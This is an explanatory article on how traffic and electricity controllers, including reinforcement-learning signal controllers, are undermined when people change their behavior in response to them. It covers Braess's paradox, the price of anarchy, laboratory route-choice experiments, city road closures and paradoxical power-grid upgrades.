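# When optimizing agents reshape the behavior of the people they optimize for

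## Controllers, rewards and the people who respond to them

Traffic signals, ramp meters (the lights that hold cars back at a motorway entrance), navigation services and electricity prices all influence how people use a shared network, but people remain free to change what they do. Engineers increasingly leave the settings to software, which they build or train to improve a single number, such as total delay. They usually calculate that number using traffic or consumption data from before the software took over. People then switch routes, leave home at another hour, make trips they would have skipped or run the dishwasher at night. As a result, the actual improvement may be smaller than the calculated one, or the software may make things worse.

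*Effects of user adaption on traffic-responsive signal control in agent-based transport simulations* (Thunig and Nagel, 2019) simulates about 33,300 commuters driving to work and back in the German city of Cottbus, which has 22 signalized intersections in its inner city. The study replaces the fixed timing plans there with two kinds of responsive signal, both of which follow hand-written rules and do not learn. One, Sylvia, cuts each green phase to five seconds and extends it only while vehicles approach. The other, which Lämmer and Helbing devised, drops the timing plan and picks the next green from local sensor readings to minimize waiting.

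When commuters kept their old routes, the Lämmer and Sylvia signals both cut inner-city travel time and delay markedly. Thunig and Nagel then let commuters choose new routes over many rounds of simulation. About 1,500 more trips went through the inner city, and nearly all of the saving there disappeared. Compared with fixed signals, the Lämmer signals still saved 104 hours of inner-city travel time a day, while Sylvia saved only 10.

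Drivers had left the bypass roads for shorter routes through the center, which shortened the average trip by about 170 meters and eased traffic on the bypasses. Total travel time across the whole network ended about 650 hours a day below its level under fixed signals, a larger saving than before drivers rerouted. Noise in the inner city also increased. The rerouting therefore eliminated the benefit for a council concerned only with travel time in the center, but increased it for a county concerned with travel time across the whole network.

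### The problem in symbols

A *controller* is whatever sets the signals, meters, prices or advice on a shared network, whether a person wrote its rules or a program learned them. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns its measurements into actions, such as queue lengths into seconds of green. The *reward* is the number the controller is meant to raise. A quantity to be lowered, such as delay, becomes a reward when its sign is reversed. *Reward specification* is the choice of what that number counts, for whom, over what period and under what limits. In Cottbus, the choice between the inner city and the whole network was part of reward specification. The *population response*, b(π), is the behavior that people settle into because of π. If they can change only their routes, they settle at or near a user equilibrium, a pattern in which no traveler can save time by switching routes while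 everyone else keeps theirs.

Write J(π, b) for the reward when the controller runs π and people behave as b. Let π₀ be the old policy and b₀ the behavior that engineers measured under it. A designer who makes the *fixed-demand assumption* treats the number, timing or routes of trips as unaffected by the policy under evaluation, and so looks for the π with the highest

J(π, b₀).

Once the policy is running, the network delivers

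J(π, b(π)).

The first expression is how well the new policy would serve people who go on behaving as they did last year. The second is how well it serves them when they behave as the policy has led them to. The gain over the old policy then splits in two:

J(π, b(π)) − J(π₀, b₀) = [J(π, b₀) − J(π₀, b₀)] + [J(π, b(π)) − J(π, b₀)]

The first bracket is the gain that the designer predicted, and the second is the effect of people's response. If the second is negative but smaller in size than the first, the response reduces the gain, as in inner Cottbus. If it is negative and larger in size, the network does worse than it would have under the old policy. The second bracket can also be positive, as it was for travel time across the whole Cottbus network.

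*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, gives a small example of a signal adjustment that makes traffic worse. Two routes share 60 seconds of green time, and drivers have divided themselves between the routes so that each takes 2.11 minutes. An engineer moves 0.3 seconds of green to the busier route so that the two will run equally close to capacity. Drivers switch to the route that gained green time, and both routes now take 2.26 minutes. Each time the engineer repeats the adjustment, a manual form of retraining, travel times get longer.

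A city may still find a reduced gain worth the money, but it can always avoid a reversed one in principle. A designer who could compute J(π, b(π)) for every candidate policy would never pick one that scores below π₀, because keeping π₀ is an option.

The practical difficulty is that b(π) is hard to know in advance. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, make this precise for signals that a city retimes from one day to the next. They write x for the timing plan, F for the number of car trips between each origin and destination, and F\*(x) for the trips that plan x eventually produces. Their reward is the number of trips served multiplied by what an average trip is worth minus what it costs the traveler. The effect of a small change in timing on J(x, F\*(x)) has two parts:

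- the change in reward with F held still;
- the change in F that the timing causes, multiplied by the effect of F on the reward.

A traffic simulator can estimate the first part. Estimating the second requires knowing how many trips each extra second of green light would attract, which a city rarely knows. Jiang and colleagues leave the second part out of their update rule and use each day's observed traffic to correct the plan. This method aims for a policy suited to the traffic it produces, which may not be the best policy available.

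Their fixed-demand term already includes drivers who change route within the day, whereas in much other work "fixed demand" means that routes are fixed too. It helps to check what the phrase means in each study, because a simulation can let people respond in one way while holding all their other choices fixed. Thunig and Nagel's simulated commuters, for example, could change route but not departure time or mode of transport, and Thunig and Nagel expected those further choices to draw in still more traffic.

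### How soon people respond

How soon a change comes depends largely on what it costs to make. The times below are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

| What people change | Rough time | Example, after new signals speed up a road |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Days | A commuter leaves the bypass for the main street |
| Departure time | Weeks | Someone who left at 6:30 to beat the queue now leaves at 7:15 |
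| Mode and number of trips | Months | A bus rider starts to drive; one weekly shopping trip becomes two |
| Car ownership, home, workplace | Years | A household moves farther out because the commute has become bearable |
| What the controller measures | Any time | Drivers learn where the detector lies and stop on it to call a green |

Unlike the travelers in the first four rows, who change how they use the network, the driver on the detector in the last row changes the information the controller receives about it.

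A two-week trial of new signals can detect the responses in the first row and perhaps a little of those in the second. The slower responses affect whether the improvement lasts, and planners' standard tools have handled them badly. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) considered both short-term and long-term changes in demand in *Travel and Emissions Impacts of Highway Operations Strategies*, a study of measures such as signal timing that improve roads without rebuilding them. Citing a 2001 review by Robert Cervero, FHWA notes that traditional travel models don't account for how travel conditions affect land use or the number of trips people make. Such models can't represent induced demand, the extra travel that occurs because travel has become quicker, cheaper or more reliable. Newer models that follow people's daily activities have partly corrected this.

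Simulated people can also adapt faster than the table suggests. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, travelers decide each day whether to drive at all, based on a remembered travel cost that moves a third of the way toward their latest experience. If a trip becomes and stays faster, the remembered cost reflects about 87 percent of the improvement after five days. This update rate is a modeling choice, and a real bus rider may take longer to buy a car.

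Waiting long enough to observe the slow responses creates a different problem, because other conditions change in the meantime. *A Data-Driven Case Study Following the Implementation of an Adaptive Traffic Control* (2022) used satellite positioning data from taxis to track speeds in Midtown Manhattan from 2011, before adaptive signals were installed, to 2016. Speeds rose within a year or two, and then the gain disappeared. The study attributes the loss to outside causes: less road space for cars, weak enforcement, more mileage by ride-hailing vehicles and more bicycles. The rest of the Midtown core, which had no adaptive signals, lost more speed over the same years. Manhattan is therefore poor evidence for a population response, although speeds would follow the same pattern if faster streets had attracted more drivers.

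### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to a later generalization by Marilyn Strathern. Both versions fit the driver on the detector, since the detector's count stops tracking the real queue. Neither explains inner Cottbus, where travel time was as good a measure after the rerouting as before it, and the saving shrank because more cars came. Goodhart's law concerns how well a measure tracks what it stands for, and it doesn't predict the size or direction of a change in behavior. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on models whose deployment changes the data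 they are used on, also rejects the idea that the field is Goodhart's law repackaged.

In 1976, Robert Lucas criticized economists' practice of using relations estimated from past data to compare untried policies. He argued that these relations reflect decisions people made under the old policy, so a new policy will change the relations. This objection applies directly to J(π, b₀), because the designer measured b₀ under π₀. It does not show that people's response will be large or harmful, and it does not rule out predicting the response. Lucas wanted economists to model the aims and constraints behind people's decisions. For a road, this means modeling why people drive at a given hour as well as counting how many do.

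In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) relates, that any economic forecast published with authority would alter the activity it forecast, and that this invalidated economic forecasting. Later scholars replied that a forecast can, in principle, equal the outcome it causes. Even so, an accurate forecast would not be enough for a controller. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which ties its problem to the Lucas critique, shows that a predictor can be well calibrated on the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible loss on them. Well calibrated means that events it rates at 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time. Similarly, a traffic plan may produce a bad pattern of traffic even if its forecast comes true.

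### What learned signal controllers train on

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts its policy toward those that bring more reward. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 apply this method to traffic signals, all in the simulator SUMO. In all five, the total number of trips does not depend on how well the signals work.

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller for a simulated intersection on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, with demand taken from vehicle counts by sensors under the road. The controller chooses green phases of 15 to 60 seconds, and its reward rises with vehicles served and falls with queues and waiting. Average delay was 27 seconds per vehicle, compared with 51 under fixed timing and 42 under a conventional controller that lengthens green as queues grow.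 Over 24 hours, each of the three served between 36,223 and 36,228 vehicles. Alsaqabi reports throughput to check whether the learned controller cut delay by serving fewer cars, and it did not. Nor did the shorter delay attract more traffic, because the simulation did not include drivers who could respond to it.

Alsaqabi also raised and lowered traffic by 15 percent and tried the weekday-trained controller on weekends. The learned controller performed best each time. These tests compare the controllers at equal traffic, which is appropriate if the counts were wrong or the day was unusual. If the new signals had drawn in the extra 15 percent, the fair comparison would be the learned controller with more traffic against fixed timing with the old traffic. In Alsaqabi's results, that is 29.4 seconds against 50.7, a cut of 42 percent. At this intersection, a response of that size with the same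 daily pattern would have reduced the gain but come nowhere near reversing it. The simulation cannot show whether 15 percent is the right size, and Alsaqabi notes that faster discharge at one junction can push congestion on to the next.

Changes in where traffic is going may be more dangerous than changes in volume. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on a single pattern of origins and destinations and another on three patterns, at a hypothetical intersection. On the pattern least like its training data, the first controller did worse than conventional sensor-driven signals for eastbound traffic, while the second still beat them on most movements. Diverse training evidently helps, but the researchers chose every pattern in advance. In *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning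 for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations*, Li, Niu and Yu (2025) trained on one fixed table of trips and then tested with fluctuations of 10, 20 and 30 percent, choosing at random whether each flow went up or down. Real travelers go where the policy has made travel faster, so the errors concentrate on the roads that the controller improved.

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2025) has the most elaborate of the five set-ups. The researchers first trained the signals at nine intersections, laid out like part of central Athens, on evenly spread traffic. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to make vehicles wait as long as possible. Every 600 seconds, it receives the average speed and density at each intersection and mixes eight demand patterns. The researchers then froze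 the adversary and retrained the signals against it. The longest average queue under any demand pattern they tested fell from 105 vehicles to 51.

Here demand reacts to the state of the roads, and so indirectly to the signals, but not in the way real travelers would. Each of the eight patterns carries 5,000 vehicles an hour, so every mixture does too, and faster travel can never attract more cars. The adversary also looks for the mixture that causes the most waiting, whereas travelers try to avoid waiting. A controller that performs well against the adversary is protected against unfavorable demand, which is valuable, but this doesn't show what happens when the controller's success changes the traffic.

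*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. In it, one program places crosswalks along a 750-meter campus street and another times the signals. Simulated pedestrians recompute their shortest paths when the layout changes, so the design shapes their routes. But the number of people walking and driving still comes from video and Wi-Fi records, which the researchers multiply by a random factor.

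SUMO does not require this choice, since Jiang and colleagues used the same simulator with travelers who could stay at home. The more likely obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Jiang and colleagues ran 60 simulated days under the old signal plan to let demand settle before their experiment began. Kwesiga and colleagues trained for 5,000 episodes of one simulated hour each, and letting demand settle for 60 days after every episode would require 300,000 simulated days.

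## Route choice and Braess's paradox on roads

Route changes are the quickest of these responses and are fairly easy to calculate, because the main assumption is that drivers want to arrive sooner. The calculation shows that a new road, or a signal plan that speeds up an old one, can delay every driver on a network even if nobody makes an extra trip.

### Wardrop's principles and Pigou's two roads

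In 1952 John Wardrop stated two principles for how traffic might divide among routes. Under the first, traffic settles into a user equilibrium, in which all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. Under the second, traffic reaches a system optimum, which minimizes drivers' total travel time. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) describes the system optimum as the work of a central controller that routes everyone.

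The economist Arthur Pigou had already shown in 1920 that selfish choices can waste time, using an example of two roads between the same two places. Suppose 1,000 drivers make the trip. The long road takes 60 minutes however many drivers use it. The short road takes 0.06 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, so it takes 60 minutes only when all 1,000 use it. No driver can do better on the long road, so they all take the short one and spend 60 minutes. A controller that sent 500 drivers down each road would leave half of them at 60 minutes and cut the others to 30, for an average of 45.

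The optimum is 500 drivers on the short road because drivers there delay each other. If x drivers are on the short road, one more spends about 0.06x minutes there and adds 0.06 minutes to each of the other x trips. The extra driver therefore adds 0.12x minutes of travel in total, and this reaches the long road's 60 minutes at x = 500. A driver choosing a route considers only their own 0.06x minutes.

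Widening a road can fail to shorten trips. Suppose the short road in the example starts out half as wide, so that a trip on it takes 0.12 minutes for each driver using it. Now 500 drivers use it, 500 use the long road, and everyone takes 60 minutes. If an engineer doubles the short road's width and assumes that the same 500 drivers will use it, she predicts trips of 30 minutes and a total saving of 250 hours. But the other 500 drivers then switch to the short road, and everyone takes 60 minutes again. Transport researchers call this the Pigou-Knight-Downs paradox.

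### Braess's network

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found a network in which rerouting turns an improvement into a loss. Round numbers make his idea easier to follow. Each morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B:

- Start to A takes (flow/100) minutes, and A to End takes 45.
- Start to B takes 45 minutes, and B to End takes (flow/100).

Flow is the number of drivers on that link. The two routes are equally good, so 2,000 drivers take each, and everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

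The city now opens a link from A to B, so short and wide that crossing it takes no time. With current traffic, a driver who goes from Start to A to B to End needs only 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. Other drivers notice and start using the link too, with equal numbers switching from each of the two old routes. The table gives trip times in minutes as more drivers switch.

| Drivers using the link | Trip over the link | Trip by an old route | Average trip |
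|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The link is the faster choice in every row, so drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use it and everyone takes 80 minutes. A driver who switched back to an old route would take 85 minutes. Everyone would save 15 minutes if they all ignored the link, but each driver is better off using it whatever the others do.

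A controller that could assign routes would do something else. If it sends z drivers over the link, each congestible road carries 2,000 + z/2 drivers and each 45-minute road carries 2,000 − z/2. The total travel time is

2 × (2,000 + z/2)² / 100 + 2 × 45 × (2,000 − z/2),

which is lowest at z = 500. The average trip is then 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds shorter than before the link opened. The burden is uneven: 500 drivers take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5, which is 2.5 minutes more than they used to. Any one of those 3,500 could save more than 20 minutes by disobeying.

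Suppose a designer who wants to lower average travel time tests this plan in a simulator where cars go where the controller sends them. The predicted saving is 0.3 minutes. Once drivers choose their own routes, the average trip takes 15.3 minutes longer than predicted, which is 15 minutes longer than with the link closed. Tolls or route advice might keep drivers closer to the plan. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) studies route advice on a Braess network.

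In Braess's example, which Nagurney and Nagurney work through, six vehicles per unit of time each have a travel time of 83 without the link and 92 with it. The system optimum leaves the link empty, so even a controller that routed every vehicle would gain nothing from it.

A signal controller may in effect add the new link by giving an existing side street an adequate green phase. The shortcut does harm because it leads drivers through both of the roads that congest easily, where previously each driver used only one. Dafermos and Nagurney proved in 1984 that a new route cannot cause the paradox if it shares no road with any existing route. A version of the paradox can also occur in power grids, although physical laws set the flows there.

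### The price of anarchy

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed a measure of this waste in 1999, and Papadimitriou later named it the price of anarchy. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) defines it as the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. A value of 1 means selfish choices waste nothing. Pigou's example gives 60/45, or 4/3, and the Braess network with 4,000 drivers gives 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

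Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if the delay on every road is linear, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the flow, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total, whatever the network's size or layout. This also limits the harm from a new road. Drivers could still use their old routes after it opens, so the best pattern on the enlarged network is at least as good as the old equilibrium. The new equilibrium therefore takes at most a third longer than the old one.

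The proof also assumes that the number of trips is fixed, each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, delays on a road depend only on that road's traffic, and traffic has settled into equilibrium. It concerns total travel time, so it gives little assurance about any one driver's trip. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reports that the corresponding ratio for the longest trip anyone makes can be unbounded, even when delays are linear.

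Delay on real roads rises more sharply with traffic than a linear model predicts. A formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, long a standard in traffic models, has delay grow with the fourth power of flow. If the short road in Pigou's example takes 60 minutes multiplied by the fourth power of the share of drivers on it, everyone still uses it and takes 60 minutes. The best split would put about 67 percent of drivers on it, for an average trip of 27.9 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 2.15. With a tenth power it is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

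These are worst cases, and *When is selfish routing bad?* notes that they typically need finely tuned traffic loads and costs. It cites an estimate for Singapore that puts an upper bound on the price of anarchy at between 1.11 and 1.22. No one can observe a city's system optimum, so any such figure depends on a model. For instance, *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) had to infer where trips in eastern Massachusetts began and ended, and what drivers preferred, before estimating the price of anarchy there.

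### How much traffic the paradox needs

In the Braess network, the link lengthens trips only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. With 2,000 drivers instead of 4,000, it shortens every trip from 55 minutes to 40. The harm peaks at 4,500 drivers, when trips take 90 minutes with the link and 67.5 without it. This one-third increase is the largest that linear delays allow. Beyond 4,500, some drivers return to the old routes, and from 9,000 upward nobody gains by using the link, so opening it changes nothing.

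The same is true of Braess's original example. Pas and Principio showed in 1997 that the paradox occurs there only if demand is between 2.58 and 8.89 vehicles per unit of time. Anna Nagurney later proved more generally that in any network with the paradox, enough extra demand will make it disappear, because drivers stop using the new route. She also gave a formula for how much extra demand is enough.

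A shortcut that helps drivers at ten in the morning, when traffic is light, may slow them down at eight, when it is heavier. A controller that can close the shortcut during busy hours could keep most of the benefit, but a controller trained only on light traffic would learn to leave it open.

### Paid drivers in the laboratory

All of this assumes that people reach the equilibrium, even when it leaves them worse off. Laboratory experiments can test this directly, because the experimenter can keep the number of travelers and the delay on each link exactly as the theory requires.

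In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) had groups repeatedly choose routes for money. In one experiment, 18 players faced a network shaped like the one above. Each route had a fixed cost of 210 and a congestible link that cost each player 10 times the number of players on it. At equilibrium each player pays 300 without the free link and 360 with it. Some groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and others did the reverse. The order made no difference. Players slowly converged on the route over the link, although their earnings fell sharply as they did. In an earlier experiment, Rapoport's team had found strong support for the paradox with groups of 10, 20 and 40.

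Players can easily work out a network with two mirror-image routes, so Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a harder one. They recruited 180 students at the University of Arizona, in ten groups of 18. The students first played 60 rounds on a network with four ordinary routes and two extra routes over free links, then 60 rounds without the links. In each round a player received 290 units minus the cost of travel. The equilibrium cost was 240 with the links and 190 without, so in theory removing the links would double earnings from 50 to 100.

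Half the groups saw what everyone had chosen after each round. The others saw only how many players had shared their own route and what they had earned. These are the averages for the last ten rounds:

| | Equilibrium | All choices shown | Own route shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players using the free links, out of 18 | 18 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Earnings per round with the links | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Earnings per round without the links | 100 | 90.6 | 95.2 |

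The links therefore cost players 36 to 40 units a round, less than the predicted 50. In the groups that saw everything, about nine of the 18 players used the free links in the first round, so the losses took time to build. The players who saw less learned more slowly and, over all 60 rounds with the links, earned 11 percent more.

In a typical group, one player never changed route in either network while several others switched almost every round, yet the overall flows were close to the prediction. This is fairly encouraging for someone designing a controller, since the controller's reward usually depends on flows and not on which person is in which lane.

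Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2007) tested both the Braess and the Pigou-Knight-Downs paradoxes in *Network Architecture and Traffic Flows*. After a network was improved, players' rerouting undermined the short-term gain in the Pigou-Knight-Downs networks and, as theory predicts, lowered their earnings in the Braess networks. Flows were close to equilibrium but differed from it systematically, and a simple model of learning from past payoffs could reproduce these differences.

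These experiments are strong evidence that people will choose the routes that produce the paradox when a network allows it. However, the players could not stay at home, leave later or take a bus, and the researchers chose the networks because the paradox occurs in them.

### Calculations on street networks

It is harder to say how often real networks have the necessary shape. A traffic modeler at the consultancy Veitch Lister argues in *Braess's paradox and generated traffic* that the classic example is contrived. The new link must join the two narrow roads in the right direction, since a link running the other way would stay empty. Demand must fall in a limited range. The example also assumes that each extra vehicle slows traffic on the narrow roads ten times as much as on the wide ones, while the modeler would expect a factor of two or three.

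The point about the factor of ten matters little. If an extra vehicle slows the narrow roads only three times as much as the wide ones, and the rest of Braess's example stays the same, opening the link still raises everyone's travel time from 90 to 98.7. The points about direction and demand are more serious, and only data about particular places can settle them.

Steinberg and Zangwill concluded in 1983, under assumptions they considered reasonable, that Braess's paradox is about as likely to occur in a network as not. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that in a class of large random networks with linear delays, the chance that closing some set of roads would speed up travel approaches certainty. But streets are not laid out at random, and real traffic has many origins and destinations, while these random networks have only one of each.

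Youn, Gastner and Jeong modeled traffic on actual street maps in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007, journal publication 2008). For Boston, they used a network of 246 one-way links and 10,000 vehicles going from Harvard Square to Boston Common, the volume at which the price of anarchy was highest. They then removed links one at a time and recalculated the equilibrium. Closing any one of six streets would have reduced delay, according to Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel*. London had seven such links for 10,000 vehicles going from Borough to Farringdon, and New York had twelve for 18,000 vehicles going from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel.

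The calculation for Boston used a steep delay formula, in which a road at capacity takes 20 percent longer than an empty one and a road at one and a half times capacity takes about 12 times as long. All the modeled traffic had the same starting point and destination. Youn and colleagues acknowledge that other endpoints would change which streets cause the paradox, and how many. A street whose closure speeds up trips from Harvard Square in the model may be essential for other trips. The results show that ordinary street layouts can contain the paradox, but a city could not use them to decide which streets to close.

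Researchers have tested for the paradox in Winnipeg more than once, using calculations rather than actual road closures. Fisk and Pallottino found examples in a model of the city in 1981. SSTI's *New study finds that road closures can alleviate congestion* (2019) describes a more recent study of the downtown street network, which calculated that selective closures would reduce total vehicle travel time.

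Drivers who know less than the theory assumes may do even worse. Li, Saad and Lokhov (2020), in *Reducing urban traffic congestion due to localized routing decisions*, simulated drivers heading for a city center who can see congestion only on the next stretch of road. The researchers added shortcuts from the most populous places to the edge of the center on ten artificial networks. Most of the shortcuts made travel worse because they drew drivers into new jams. A few improved it, by up to 10 percent in light traffic and 20 percent in heavy traffic. The researchers call the result only reminiscent of Braess's paradox because their drivers never settle into a user equilibrium. They suggest that drivers might learn to avoid the crowded shortcuts if they had wider information and repeated the trip.

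### Stuttgart, 42nd Street and Seoul

Popular accounts rely on three cases in which a city closed a road and traffic reportedly improved. To count as Braess's paradox, a closure has to speed up the same set of trips. Showing this would require travel times on the surrounding routes before and after the closure, and evidence that people had not stopped driving, shifted to another hour or switched to transit.

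**Stuttgart, around 1969.** In the usual version, the city built a new street to relieve its center, congestion got worse, and traffic improved only after the city closed the street again. Nagurney and Nagurney trace this to a 1969 work by Knödel, whose 1967 seminar had inspired Braess's paper. John Murchland, who introduced the paradox to English readers in 1970, cited Knödel for a milder claim, that major road improvements in central Stuttgart had not brought the expected benefits. Neither version includes traffic counts, travel times or a period of observation. The milder version doesn't mention a closure, and if it is right, the new capacity may just have attracted more traffic.

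On April 22, 1990, New York City's transportation commissioner closed 42nd Street for Earth Day. People expected a historic traffic jam, but none came. Gina Kolata, writing in *The New York Times* that year, suggested that this might be a real example of Braess's paradox. Later retellings make stronger claims, and Science Norway's *Closing a road can reduce traffic* calls it one of the most famous cases. The closure lasted only one day, a Sunday, when few people commute. Drivers had also heard predictions of chaos, so many may have stayed away or traveled at another time. The reports note the lack of jams but give no measured travel times, and a single unusual day could not show what routes drivers would have settled into if the street had stayed closed.

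**Seoul, 1999 and 2003 onward.** The evidence from Seoul is much better, but it counts against the paradox. In 1999, the city shut one of its three main tunnels. Nagurney and Nagurney relay a newspaper report that traffic flow improved. In Streetsblog NYC's *Seoul's New Heart* (2006), a planner named Hwang recalls that car volumes dropped and calls this a case of Braess's paradox. Fewer cars would be enough to explain smoother traffic without the paradox.

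The city then demolished the elevated motorway above the Cheonggyecheon, a covered stream in the center, and cut the street below from four lanes to two in each direction. The corridor had carried more than 168,000 cars a day, 62.5 percent of which were only passing through, according to Seoul Solution's *Restoration Plans for Cheonggye Stream*. Scientific American later wrote that the city's traffic flow had improved.

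Chung, Hwang and Bae (2012), in *The loss of road capacity and self-compliance*, monitored traffic volumes and speeds for several years and surveyed travelers. Speeds fell right after the work, as one would expect without Braess's paradox. Subway use rose and the number of road trips fell. Seoul Solution's *Removal of Overpasses in Seoul to Improve the Cityscape & Transportation Environment* likewise describes congestion as milder than people had feared, which does not mean that traffic improved.

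Seoul also reformed its bus system while it demolished the motorway, according to Harvard GSD (2020). Landscape Performance Series' *Cheonggyecheon Stream Restoration Project* mentions new rapid bus lines and measures to discourage driving. Between 2003 and 2008, bus ridership rose by 15.1 percent and subway ridership by 3.3 percent, according to the Global Designing Cities Initiative's *Global Street Design Guide*. A strong objection raised at Sightline, a research center in Seattle, is that Braess's paradox strictly applies when the number of car trips stays the same, and in Seoul it fell.

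When people can give up trips, it becomes unclear what counts as a paradox, as Hallefjord and colleagues pointed out in 1994. They constructed a network in which a new road both increases travel time and reduces the number of trips. Seoul also ended up with fewer road trips after it removed a road. A city can't judge from average speed alone whether such a change left its people better off, because average speed leaves out everyone who no longer drives, including commuters who are happy on the new bus and people who gave up trips that mattered to them.

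## Electricity networks: physical paradoxes and responsive customers

Strengthening one power line can overload another, much as a new road can slow every driver. On a grid, this happens even if nobody changes their behavior. But electricity customers do respond to prices and payments, and their responses have created new peaks in demand and led to payments for savings that never happened.

### How power divides among lines

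A driver takes one route at a time, but power flowing from a power station to a town divides among all the lines that connect them. Nobody chooses the split. In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at every point rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. The generators and motors turn in step, yet some run slightly ahead of others in the cycle. Engineers express this lead as a phase angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. Power flows along a line from the end that is ahead to the end that is behind. Witthaut and Timme (2012), in *Braess's paradox in oscillator networks, desynchronization and power outage*, write the power flowing from machine i to machine j as

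K_ij × sin(φ_i − φ_j),

where K_ij is the capacity of the line and φ_i and φ_j are the two phase angles. Their model holds voltage levels constant, while in fuller models the flow also depends on the voltage at each end.

Two conditions then determine the flows. At every point, the power coming in must equal the power going out. Around any closed loop of lines, the phase differences must add up to zero or another multiple of 360 degrees, because the loop ends at the machine where it began.

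A small example shows how an upgrade can do harm. Four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order on a ring. A and C each generate 100 megawatts (MW), and B and D each use 100 MW. The four lines are identical, and each carries about 10 MW for every degree of phase difference between its ends, as long as the angles are small. Each line therefore carries 50 MW, with a phase difference of 5 degrees.

Engineers now triple the strength of the line from A to D, so that it carries 30 MW per degree. If it still carried 50 MW, A would be only 1.7 degrees ahead of D. But the other way around the ring, from A through B and C to D, the angle falls by 5 degrees, rises by 5 and falls by 5, which puts A 5 degrees ahead. Both can't be true, so the flows have to change. The two conditions hold again once an extra 10 MW circulates from A to D to C to B and back to A. This extra flow adds to the old flow on the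 two lines where they run in the same direction, and reduces it on the two where they run in opposite directions.

| Line | Flow before | Flow after | Phase difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D (strengthened) | 50 MW | 60 MW | 2° |
| C to B | 50 MW | 60 MW | 6° |
| A to B | 50 MW | 40 MW | 4° |
| C to D | 50 MW | 40 MW | 4° |

If the original lines overheat above 55 MW, the upgrade overloads the line from C to B, on the far side of the ring, even though no town generates or uses more power than before.

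Witthaut and Timme studied a more drastic failure, in which added capacity stops a network from running steadily. The sine in their formula can't exceed 1, so a line has a maximum flow however large the phase difference. They modeled four generators that each supply power P and four consumers that each use P. This network can run steadily if every line has a capacity above P. With a capacity of 1.03P, the simulated machines settled into step. When they doubled the capacity of one line, or added a new one, the machines fell out of step. No steady state existed, because the redistributed flow would have exceeded the maximum on other lines. In a real grid, this could cause a power outage.

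Witthaut and Timme also tested 20 new lines on a map of the British high-voltage grid, which had 120 nodes and 165 existing lines. Seven of the new lines reduced the line capacity that the grid needed to stay synchronized, eleven made no difference and two increased it. For one of the two harmful lines, the critical overload was two links away. The researchers placed ten equal generators on the map at random, so the test shows that the paradox can occur in such a layout but doesn't identify bad places to build in Britain. Their follow-up, *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013), uses a more detailed model of a 110-kilovolt grid and gives an example of a new line that raises the highest load on lines elsewhere.

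### A laboratory grid and the German network

Earlier experiments had used small tabletop circuits. Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, built a laboratory grid with four nodes. Two were synchronous machines, the type used in conventional power stations, and two were electronic inverters that imitate such machines. When the researchers strengthened line 4 by lowering its reactance, its opposition to alternating current, from 0.25 to 0.01 ohms, the current fell on line 3, next to the upgrade, and rose on line 2, farther away, as in the ring of four towns. The measurements matched their calculations. They did not push the grid to failure, which would have destroyed the equipment.

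Their prediction tool follows from the circulating flow. It asks whether strengthening a given line will add to the flow on the most heavily loaded line in the grid:

1. Note the direction of the flow on the line to be strengthened, say from s to t.
2. Find the shortest path from t back to s that includes the most heavily loaded line.
3. If the path crosses that line in the direction in which power already flows, predict that the upgrade will increase its load. If it crosses in the opposite direction, predict relief.

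In the ring, the path from D back to A crosses the line between C and B in the same direction as the line's flow, so the tool correctly predicts a higher load there. Schäfer and colleagues tested the tool in simulations of four types of network. It identified 72 to 89 percent of the harmful upgrades, and about 3 to 11 percent of its predictions were wrong. It makes no prediction when equally short paths point in opposite directions. Grid operators can already compute the exact effect of a change, so the tool is mainly useful for understanding the cause, or for a quick check when there is no time for a full simulation.

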